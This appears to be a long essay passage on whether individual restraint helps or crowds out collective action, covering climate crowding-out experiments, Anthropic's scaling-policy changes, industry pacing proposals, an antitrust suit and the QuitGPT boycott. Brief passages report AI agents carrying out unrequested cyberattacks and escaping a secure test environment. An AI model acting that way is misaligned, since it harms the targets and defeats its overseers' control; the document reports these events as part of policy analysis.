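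In *Moderating spillover*, Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021) repeated the test with 3,182 Americans. One group ticked off common actions such as turning off fans. A second group also wrote about how these actions related to their values, and a control group did neither. Half of each group read that a tax of $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide would cost the average consumer about $60 a month. The other half read that polluting industries would have to pay the tax.

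Such effects are usually measured by *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. The checklist alone reduced support for the consumer tax (*d* = 0.16). It had no clear effect when industry paid the tax, or when people had also written about their values. Changing who appeared to pay had an effect about six times as large (*d* = 0.98). People who had filled in the checklist were more likely to think the consumer tax was unfair because they were already doing a lot.

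In a second experiment, 1,599 people all read about the consumer tax. This time the checklist reduced support by only 0.09, which could be due to chance. Support was 49.8% in the control group, 45% after the checklist, and 57% among people who also explained how their actions related to their values, their identity and their views on how people should live. Sparkman and colleagues asked this group for motives other than saving money, because about a third of the people who wrote about their values in the first experiment had mentioned money, and wanting to save money is a poor reason to favour a tax.

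Combining the two experiments gives a fall in support of 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Where opinion is evenly divided, a fall of that size means that about five in every hundred people stop supporting the policy. If a campaign gave such checklists to a tenth of all voters, overall support would drop by about half a percentage point. That could decide a close referendum, but it is far too small an effect to mean that private action replaces politics.

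Crowding out has also appeared in New Zealand. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes a survey of 1,846 owners of small rural properties. Those who first read about the importance of individual action to save energy and reduce waste gave less support to national climate policy. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022), the academic paper on this research, reports a stronger effect among people who worried more about climate change. So, as with Werfel's question about recycling, the people most affected were not looking for an excuse to do nothing.

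Three American surveys from 2021 and 2022, with nearly 6,000 respondents in total, produced different results. According to the Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior?*, reminders of past actions made people feel that they had done enough, but also strengthened their sense of being environmentally minded. These feelings have opposite effects on willingness to act collectively, which may be why the reminders did not change it overall. Support for a carbon tax on individuals did not change either, but support for one on companies rose.

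### Nudges and the carbon tax

Governments can also offer the public a painless remedy, such as a nudge, which changes how a choice is presented but leaves people free to choose. For example, a government might enroll households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opt out. *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) cites 2019 experiments by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein as evidence that offering a nudge can weaken support for stronger measures.

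Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein asked people to imagine they were policymakers. Some could adopt a carbon tax of $40 a ton or do nothing. Others could adopt the tax, a green electricity nudge, both or neither. In later experiments everyone considered both policies, and only the order varied.

| Participants | Support for the tax alone, or when it came first | Support for the tax with a nudge available, or when the nudge came first |
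|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | 70% | 55% |
| 401 people online | 72% | 63% |
| 399 people online, tax described as painful | 46% | 38% |
| 402 people online, tax described as painful | 45% | 26% |
| 400 people online, tax described as painful, nudge about pensions | 44% | 44% |
| 409 people online, order varied | 61% | 43% |
| 321 policy school graduates, order varied | 76% | 59% |

The falls in the second and third rows could be due to chance, but the effect across the environmental experiments was 0.30, more than twice what Sparkman and colleagues found for checklists. The pension nudge had no effect, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the green nudge, which stayed at about 86%.

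Participants generally rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax, although it would reduce emissions far less. In the last experiment, 60% of people who considered the nudge first supported the tax, compared with 72% of those who also learned how little the nudge would achieve. Their support for the nudge hardly changed. Telling people that lower taxes elsewhere could offset the cost increased support for the tax by the same amount.

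All these decisions were hypothetical, and a default electricity plan requires almost nothing of a household. The experiments therefore test how people react when a policy that imposes a small burden is offered beside one that imposes a large burden. This choice is closer to Maniates's story of manufacturers who promoted recycling after fighting the bottle bills than to Johnson's herder, who would have to give up some of her animals.

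### The individual frame and the system frame

In 2022, Loewenstein and the psychologist Nick Chater drew on these findings to argue that behavioural scientists, themselves included, had been wrong to try to solve social problems through individual behaviour. They called this approach the i-frame and contrasted it with the s-frame, which focuses on the taxes, laws and infrastructure that shape behaviour. They judged the results of individual interventions disappointingly small. They also thought this approach drew attention and support away from regulation, and that companies opposed to regulation had long promoted the i-frame for that reason.

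Hagmann, Loewenstein, Chater and a colleague tested the claim about attention in five experiments published in 2023. According to Ghasemi and colleagues, people who had seen individual measures then proposed more individual solutions than people who had seen systemic ones. They also held individuals more responsible and rated systemic measures as less effective.

Ghasemi and colleagues found in two countries that seeing individual climate measures did not reduce support for systemic ones. In their first experiment, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students rated ten measures. Some saw eight individual measures and two systemic ones, some saw the reverse, and a control group saw five of each. In the second, 624 members of the Australian public either rated eight measures of a single kind or took a science quiz.

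With about 208 people in each group, the second experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was roughly 0.27 or larger. Its null result is therefore evidence against crowding out as strong as Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found, but the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.12.

Critics of Chater and Loewenstein, including the philosophers Michael Brownstein, Daniel Kelly and Alex Madva, reject the contrast between the two frames. They argue that individual choices help shape the system, because companies look at what people buy and eat to judge what will sell, politicians to judge what voters will accept, and neighbours to judge what is normal. Cripps had made a similar point about vegan food. This is a fair objection to ignoring individual behaviour, but it does not answer the complaint about companies. An industry can use talk of personal habits to delay a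 law even if the talk changes few voters' minds, for instance by giving politicians something easier to announce, and surveys of the public cannot rule this out.

### What people do next

Psychologists call the effect of one green act on others spillover. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined 77 estimates of it from 22 studies. Getting people to do one green thing slightly increased their intention to do another (an effect size of 0.17), but had almost no effect on what they did (−0.03) or on their support for policy (−0.01). *More green than gray?* (Geiger, Brick and colleagues, 2021), a larger update covering 26,613 people, put the effect on behaviour at 0.01, with a plausible range from −0.13 to 0.16. It did not include policy support.

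Averages this close to zero can result from positive and negative effects that cancel out. Geiger and colleagues found that positive spillover was more likely when a campaign explained its reasons and appealed to protecting the environment, and less likely when it offered money. This agrees with what Sparkman and colleagues found when they asked people about their values.

Most research on crowding out measures neither votes nor letters to politicians, which is a weakness because people don't always act as they intend. Lacasse (2017), in *Can't Hurt, Might Help*, came closer to testing Hourdequin's hope. She recruited 125 people through community organisations and randomly assigned some to take up a new green habit of their choice for three weeks. They became more likely to contact their senator about climate change, though the habit had little direct effect on their support for policies.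 Experimenters rarely assign the restraint itself, as Lacasse did, but her sample was small and she looked at about five outcomes. With five independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23%.

*Personal climate actions do not crowd out collective action and policy support* (Ghasemi, Paas and colleagues, 2026) used annual surveys of 2,778 Australians between 2021 and 2024. One-off surveys had shown that people who live more greenly also support climate policy more, but concern about the climate could cause both. Surveying the same people repeatedly is a better way to test whether one leads to the other, though not as good as an experiment. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Do small climate habits help or hurt the bigger cause?* (2026), habits such as recycling and using reusable cups neither distracted people from collective action nor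 led them towards it.

Collective action and policy support both declined slightly over the period. UNSW's *Recycling isn't a distraction but it won't stop climate change either* (2026) reports that private habits stayed fairly stable, so growth in private effort cannot explain the decline. The panel is the best evidence about ordinary habits, and it supports neither Johnson's fear nor Hourdequin's hope. It is weaker evidence about people who give up their cars.

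### Advocates who practise what they preach

A campaigner's restraint may influence her audience even if it doesn't change her own politics. In online experiments published in 2016 and 2019, Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber described climate experts who used either a lot of energy or a little. Participants found the high emitters much less credible and were less willing to follow their advice on saving energy. In the 2019 experiments, a large carbon footprint also reduced support for the policies the expert recommended. The damage was much smaller if the expert had since cut back.

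This supports Hourdequin's point, which Johnson conceded, that a campaigner may need to cut her emissions to be persuasive. It also suggests that she can repair her reputation by changing her habits. However, the participants had just learned about the footprint from the researchers, whereas real audiences often hear about it from an opponent.

*Climate hypocrisy and environmental integrity* (Beck 2023) traces such attacks back at least to 1993, when the radio host Rush Limbaugh accused Al Gore of hypocrisy. The activist Bill McKibben has reported that hired photographers followed him and published pictures of him with plastic shopping bags. Opponents who will criticize someone for a plastic bag can find fault with almost anybody, so further personal cuts give less and less protection.

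Beck defines hypocrisy as pretending to a virtue one lacks, and adds that people can avoid it by admitting they do not yet live by the standard they recommend. On this definition, Sinnott-Armstrong's driver is not a hypocrite if he is open about his car. But he may still lose credibility, because an audience can doubt how serious he is without thinking he has lied.

In a 2018 field study, Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues examined a programme in which volunteer organisers promoted solar panels in 58 American towns. Organisers who had installed panels through the programme recruited 62.8% more households than those who had not.

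The towns did not choose their organisers at random, and someone keen enough to buy panels may also be a better recruiter. Kraft-Todd and colleagues therefore ran three randomised survey experiments with 1,805 people and found the same pattern. When an organiser owned panels, people inferred that the organiser really believed in them. Lawford-Smith described this kind of signal, but the residents were deciding whether to buy a product that could lower their bills. The study shows that an example can spread the same private act, but not that owning solar panels helps anyone to win votes for a carbon tax.

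### Whether to keep the no-difference claim quiet

If people do less when they believe their own contribution is useless, someone who accepts the no-difference objection might wonder whether to say so. Glover wrote in 1975 that people who accept the objection should sometimes not publicise it. Voiron and Puumala (2025), in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, develop this idea for act consequentialists, who judge each act by its results. They borrow from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought it could be right to recommend a moral principle one does not believe.

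Voiron and Puumala take no side on whether a single person's emissions matter. They argue that the practical problem is that many people believe their own emissions don't matter, and others think the effect is too small to be worth a sacrifice. If enough people felt bound to cut back anyway, their cuts would add up. They cite an estimate that changes such as eating plant-based food, driving less and renovating houses could cut the average French footprint of 10.8 tonnes by 2.8 tonnes, almost a third of the reduction needed to reach 2 tonnes.

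A consequentialist could promote this result by preaching principles she considers false, such as a duty of integrity or the green virtues that Jamieson recommended. She could also overstate a principle she accepts, or just not criticise people who say every emission is wrong.

The obvious objection is that this is manipulation by an elite. John Rawls held that the principles governing people's lives must be publicly justifiable to them. Voiron and Puumala reply that Rawls was concerned mainly with coercion and the basic structure of society, while they propose only persuasion. They add that a policy of secrecy can be publicly justified, as with intelligence agencies, and that consequentialists need not accept Rawls's requirement. To avoid asking too much, they would target only luxury emissions, such as those from holiday flights.

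They also forbid deception about facts, and they bar researchers from using the method in their work because losing public trust in science would be disastrous. The ban on factual deception is hard to keep, since whether one drive changes anyone's prospects is largely a factual question. Their own example of exaggeration is a simplified, emotive account of the harm an average person causes, and a speaker who knows it is misleading deceives her audience about causes as well as morality. Staying silent about philosophical doubts is easier to defend, because a campaign speaker isn't obliged to mention every doubt she has.

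The experiments also suggest that a campaign could lose some support for laws if it overstates what each person's restraint achieves. Werfel's respondents supported the tax less when they gave more weight to individual action, and reading about the importance of individual action had a similar effect in New Zealand. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found that telling people how little a weak remedy would do restored support for a strong one without making the weak one unpopular. Their weak remedy was a nudge, but the finding probably applies to one person's emissions cuts too. A campaigner can truthfully say that one household's cuts are tiny, that the cuts of millions of households together are not, and that a law is the surest way to get them.

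Secrecy would also risk her credibility. Voiron and Puumala accept, without emphasising it, that their view might permit someone to preach restraint and then secretly fly on holiday. If Attari and her colleagues are right, discovery would damage the advocate's reputation and reduce support for the policies she recommended. Voiron and Puumala call their method only a supplement, and would prioritise political change where it is more efficient.

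### When restraint helps and when it hinders

Stated support for policy depends heavily on what people hear along with the request to cut back. The worst combination is a list of their good deeds followed by a bill. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) advises campaigners to present private acts as steps towards limiting climate change, which gives people less reason to feel that they have finished. Asking people how those acts reflect their values can turn a small loss of support into a small gain. Campaigners probably also help by visibly cutting their own emissions, especially if they used to emit a lot.

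There is less evidence on political action, and most of it shows no effect either way. Lacasse's volunteers became more willing to contact a senator, but reminding Americans of their private actions did not change their willingness to act collectively, and everyday habits did not lead the Australians to activism. People who want others to write to politicians or join a campaign should therefore ask them to, rather than rely on recycling to lead them to it. The Institute for Public Relations similarly concludes from the American surveys that direct appeals for collective action may work better than reminders of private actions.

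Johnson and Hourdequin were mainly concerned with larger commitments than those tested in these experiments. None of the experiments assigned people to give up flying or driving for a year and then recorded whether they voted, donated or organised more than before.

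## 2023 to 2026: AI developers and the promise to stop alone

When a household gives up its car, other drivers burn only part of the fuel it saves. When a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, holds back, its rivals may make up for much more of what it forgoes. They can serve its customers, hire its researchers and buy the chips it would have used. Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop alone if it could not make its models safe enough. It withdrew that promise in 2026, for a reason very close to Johnson's.

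### The commitment of 2023

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards against misuse and theft once a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If Anthropic could not put those safeguards in place in time, it would pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, quote the company's description of the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. They wrote on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, but spoke only for themselves.

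Anthropic's policy at first made an exception to the promise to stop only for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version, in 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards, and it would then put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate. The policy therefore already let the company replace restraint with advocacy.

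Anthropic also wanted to influence others. When it announced the new policy, it recalled hoping for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards (Anthropic 2026). This partly happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish such frameworks. Hourdequin could cite this as a strong example of one party's conduct spreading to others and then into law. But the other companies copied a document, and they had no pause to copy because Anthropic had so far managed to put the required safeguards in place.

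The company had also hoped that its tests would show governments when to act. By 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available before it ended.

### What version 3.0 changed

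On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its whole scaling policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Johnson had predicted much the same for scrupulous herders. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened among AI developers, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

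The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. For models that could automate much of AI research, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that no catastrophe will follow. Making that argument would probably require security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard if other developers don't. In Cripps's terms, it gave up the mimicking duty but kept the promotional one, since it promises to advance the recommendations through research, example and advocacy.

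It still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can show that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then delay until it has contained the risk at least as well as they have.

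A company with a clear lead loses least by delaying, so the first promise is a small commitment. The second resembles the boat owner's offer to stay in port if enough others do, except that it requires evidence about every rival. If each of four rivals had an independent 80% chance of supplying that evidence, the chance that all four would is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If every company adopted the same condition, they might all wait for one another indefinitely.

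Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation Anthropic said it was preparing for. Five weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. Anthropic described the changes in this version as mostly clarifications.

In the announcement, Anthropic also justified the change by saying that one company may be unable to build the strongest safeguards. It cited researchers at RAND, a think tank, who judged that nobody can yet achieve the security needed against the most capable state hackers. This excuses a company for lacking the safeguards, but the 2023 policy already required Anthropic to pause in that case, and any company can pause on its own. The argument for dropping the promise therefore depends on the claim that stopping alone would do no good, or would do harm.

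### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favorably. As they saw it, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise, pause when necessary and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the exit, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They preferred the third. They also noted Anthropic's point that the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

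However, some people have reportedly lost trust in Anthropic and complain that it made the commitment look more binding than it was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, says its biggest change is the move away from implied promises to pause. Others maintain that the old commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

The critics have a fair complaint that Johnson's argument does not resolve. A herder with no prior duty to hold back acquires one if she promises her neighbours to do so and they plan around it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Anyone who joined because of the promise to pause has lost something they relied on. The exit in the footnote weakens this complaint, but less so if Anthropic knew that people had overlooked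 it and did not correct them. The company did at least withdraw the promise openly and before it had to pause, which was more honest than breaking it in secret. But other people get very little assurance from a promise that lasts only until it becomes hard to keep.

Williams and Freund also regretted losing the signal that a pause would have sent. It would have shown that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have moved others to solve the collective problem. They doubted that Anthropic would have the same effect by admitting unacceptable risk in a report while defending the release of a model. But they had never thought a pause likely. They concluded, much as Johnson would have, that a company with this view of the problem should be pressing harder for regulation than Anthropic was.

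### The calls for legislated pacing

Anthropic's public demands then grew. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move slowly, like Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he asked for mandatory tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or automate AI research.

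In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, as he called it, in which a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two would now be very useful.

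His plan had three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators access similar to employees', developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone, while the other two required agreements.

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Others distrusted Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that the company was winning that competition and preparing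 to sell shares to the public. He asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

On 29 September it got permission to do so. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies agreed with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord creates no binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Johnson thought an effective agreement needs monitoring and penalties. The audits provide some of the monitoring, but the accord is voluntary and has no penalties.

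On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also announced that Anthropic, ahead of any law, will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), the company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

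Several people who share his worries thought this was far too little. Häggström had earlier compared the September plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he thought 85 was closer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably need an international deal. He wants AI research paused as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the offer is serious, which applies Hourdequin's argument for restraint as a message to countries. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

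### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make these products. They allege that the executives' statements of 12 September amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, and that slowing down would make their subscriptions less valuable. Amodei had foreseen this legal risk and asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies did not need to wait for one.

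The plaintiffs object to "collective restraint" through private agreements between rivals, but not to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They cite a July statement by employees of several AI companies as further evidence. According to Fortune, they also do not object to companies asking for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law.

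That would take away what Johnson saw as an organiser's great advantage, the ability to talk to the others. If the plaintiffs are right, executives who discuss common limits with their rivals risk breaking the law, and even a public offer to slow down if rivals do might count against them. Such laws exist for a good reason, since companies that agree to restrict what they produce usually do so at their customers' expense. But they make frontier developers depend on the government for an agreement much more than herders or fishermen do, and the government had just turned them down.

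### Johnson's conditions applied to companies

Competition between developers fits some of Johnson's conditions better than climate change does, and others worse.

| | Shared pasture | Carbon emissions | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can others take what one user gives up? | Yes | In part, through lower fuel prices | Largely |
| How many users are there? | Tens or hundreds | Billions | A handful |
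| Can they negotiate? | Yes | Only through governments | Yes, within antitrust law |
| Could one user cause the disaster alone? | Rarely | No | Possibly |

The last row matters most because Johnson excluded users who can do all the damage themselves. A developer whose model might cause a catastrophe is, or may be, such a user, so stopping removes the danger it would create.

Suppose, with invented figures, that five developers each have an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18.5%. If one stops and the rest carry on as before, it falls to 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15.1%. If the others take over its customers and chips and become more dangerous as a result, each one's chance would have to rise from 4% to about 5% to cancel the benefit.

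The case for stopping is weaker if the company is unusually careful. If its own risk is 1% and each rival's is still 4%, the total is 15.9%, and its withdrawal reduces that only to 15.1%. If its absence also raised each rival's risk from 4% to just over 4.2%, the world would be no safer. Anthropic's argument is therefore strong if the company is much safer than its rivals, or if its departure would make them much more reckless. These are factual claims, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing both.

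A withdrawal could also make rivals safer. Amodei writes that a leading company can get others to improve their safety practices, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If so, falling back should slow the field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race as well as to copy its safety practices, and that those practices are far from good enough. Amodei can answer that the good influence outweighs the bad. That may be true, but it depends on estimating two large effects, and it gives up the claim that one company's conduct makes no difference.

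A single company can also clearly pause for a short time. Fortune published a report in September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had escaped from a secure test environment.

Amodei accepts a limit to the argument from competition. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. By the reasoning of version 3.0, stopping would leave the work to less careful developers, but he seems to think, as Johnson did about the poisoner, that some risks are too great to impose on people whatever others do. Most of his critics think Anthropic has already reached that point.

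### Showing good faith

Like Sinnott-Armstrong's driver, Anthropic is consistent, since the laws it asks for would bind it too. But the driver gains only a pleasant afternoon while he waits for a law, whereas an AI developer may gain a fortune, and it can use its support for a law it doesn't expect to pass as an excuse for carrying on. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes sceptics who see the company's warnings as business strategy. Anthropic therefore has to offer evidence that a company looking for an excuse would not offer.

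The 14-day wait is poor evidence because it is too small a sacrifice to convince anyone. It is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the wait Amodei wants the law to require, though Johnson's later view might permit that gap. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors either thought the wait would cost little or expected the proposed laws to favour the company. The six-week delay in training is a larger sacrifice. Admitting outside evaluators is better evidence still, because a company that meant to cheat would have a strong reason to keep them out.

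Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed but has improved. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a proposal to stop American states from regulating AI when there was no federal law to replace theirs. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes, he now wants any federal law to let states go further in most areas, and he does not want compliance with it to shield companies from lawsuits. Both positions could be expensive for Anthropic. His support for three bills intended to hold back China proves less, because they would mainly burden Anthropic's competitors.

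Version 3.0 usefully requires Anthropic to publish what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation if it decides that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk and defends its own models partly by pointing to everyone else's. This makes advocacy a condition of using the argument from competition, but the rule sets no minimum, so the company could satisfy it with a few speeches. An executive whose essay draws public responses from three rivals within a day owes more than that, since he has an unusual degree of what Schwenkenbecher calls "collective ability". How much Anthropic spends on getting particular bills passed, and whether it still supports them after legislators add provisions it dislikes, would be better evidence of its commitment than another essay.

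## 2023 to 2026: users, employees and citizens facing AI risk

Most people who worry about AI do not run an AI company, so they cannot pause the training of a frontier model. A user can cancel a subscription and an employee can resign or refuse certain work, but a citizen who neither builds nor buys AI has almost nothing to abstain from. Johnson, Sinnott-Armstrong and Cripps had herders, drivers and polluters in mind, and few people have directly applied their arguments to AI.

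### Cancelling a subscription

In February 2023 OpenAI began selling a better version of ChatGPT for $20 a month, and effective altruists who feared an AI catastrophe discussed whether to boycott it. One argument for a boycott was that subscribers pay a company to build what they fear. Another was that abstaining adds credibility, since someone who has turned down a popular product may find it easier to start a conversation about its dangers. Many animal rights activists are vegans for similar reasons.

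The main argument against a boycott was that systemic change matters more than personal change. One subscription makes little or no difference, and publicising a boycott might distract people from safety research and lobbying. People who never use these systems may also understand them less well, and a subscriber who earns more with ChatGPT's help could donate the extra income. One reply was that a boycott would make more sense if there were a movement to recruit others. This exchange closely resembles the one between Johnson and Hourdequin, but the participants argued from the record of other boycotts and themselves made the claim about AI.

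One person leaving ChatGPT has almost no effect on OpenAI's finances. A subscription costs $240 a year, and Alberto writes in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* that the company was aiming for about $30 billion of revenue in 2026. A subscriber who leaves therefore reduces that revenue by about one part in 125 million. Someone who never paid may even save the company money by leaving, since it no longer has to run the model for her.

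The same $240 is a much larger share of spending on AI politics than of OpenAI's revenue. AI executives and investors set up Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections), to oppose regulation. Action Network's *No AI money in politics*, a petition against it, puts its size at $200 million. A $240 gift to its opponents would equal about one part in 830,000 of that, which is 150 times its share of OpenAI's revenue. Shares of spending are only a rough guide to influence, but the difference is so large that a worried user probably does more good by giving the money to advocates of regulation than by keeping it from OpenAI. She can do both by cancelling her subscription and donating the $20 a month.

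### University bans

The philosopher Karl de Fine Licht (2025) applies the older debate to AI users in *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*. He asks whether a university should ban or heavily restrict its students' use of generative AI. Over 27% of leading American research universities already discourage such use. He considers the environment, exploited workers, privacy and students' learning, but not catastrophic risk.

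Companies train general-purpose models centrally and would do so whether or not one university's students used them. De Fine Licht discusses Parfit's warning against ignoring small effects but, citing Sinnott-Armstrong, treats one university's contribution to climate change as effectively zero. A ban might not reduce use, since students could keep using the models secretly and without guidance.

He is more hopeful about universities acting together. AI companies want them as customers and recruit their graduates, so together they could demand better conditions for the low-paid workers who moderate disturbing material. He concludes that a university lacks strong grounds for a ban but plausibly has a responsibility to work against exploitation. Johnson reached a similar conclusion about the commons, but the application to AI is de Fine Licht's own.

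His comparison is uneven, because he sets a ban by one university against pressure from many. A single university's letter to OpenAI would probably achieve as little as its ban, and a joint ban by hundreds of universities might get a company's attention. His argument therefore favours coordination, which can include abstaining. In a shorter piece, *Should Universities Restrict Generative AI?*, he doubts that even a ban by every university would change the course of AI development. If he is right, companies have little reason to fear losing universities as customers, though they may still care what future recruits think of them.

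De Fine Licht also answers people who think it wrong to take part in a harmful system whatever the effects. Computers contain minerals from mines that exploit workers and damage the environment, so this principle would also require a university to give up computers, without which it could hardly function. This is a good objection to a strict rule against taking part, but not to Vance's narrower principle, which condemns contributing to a severe harm only when a person would lose little by staying out. That principle may not excuse using ChatGPT, since universities managed without it until late 2022.

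Under Vance's principle, a user should cancel if she believes that AI companies are imposing a severe risk and she hardly needs the product. If she relies on it for her job, she has a good reason not to cancel, and her main duty is then to press for rules.

### QuitGPT

The boycott campaign QuitGPT began in January 2026, after news that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given millions of dollars to a super PAC supporting President Trump. It grew quickly at the end of February, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms, partly over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon instead.

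QuitGPT's organisers set out their demands in an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps whistleblowers in technology companies (*Raving Against the Machine*). They want OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the industry's super PACs. They also want the company to bar the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They say theirs is "not an anti-AI movement", and none of their demands concerns the risk that AI will escape human control.

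The campaign's numbers are hard to reconcile. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* reports that in March the campaign said on its website that 2.5 million people had taken some action and 1.5 million of them had cancelled paid subscriptions. In the later interview, the organisers said 4.5 million people had joined, but estimated that the campaign had directly caused only a little over 200,000 cancellations. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* reports that the campaign counts shares on social media as well as signatures, which explains part of the discrepancy. At $20 a month, 200,000 subscriptions are worth $48 million a year, about 0.16% of OpenAI's revenue target.

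Independent measurements show a sharp reaction that soon faded. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that Americans deleted ChatGPT almost four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. Daily users fell by 13% that day, but some of the drop was probably due to the weekend, since there were only 2% fewer users than a week earlier. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store, but ChatGPT was back in first place within about ten days.

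Later data do not show how much effect the boycott had. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of daily users among the leading chatbot apps fell to 38.7% in March, but this was its fourth monthly fall in a row. YipitData, a market research firm, followed about 41,000 people who were paying for ChatGPT and not for Claude at the end of 2025. Six months later 80% of them were still paying, but without a figure for an ordinary half-year it is unclear whether a 20% loss is unusual. The organisers point out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he had handled the Pentagon deal badly. His admission is some evidence of pressure, but it did not meet their demands.

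### Why a boycott is not unilateral restraint

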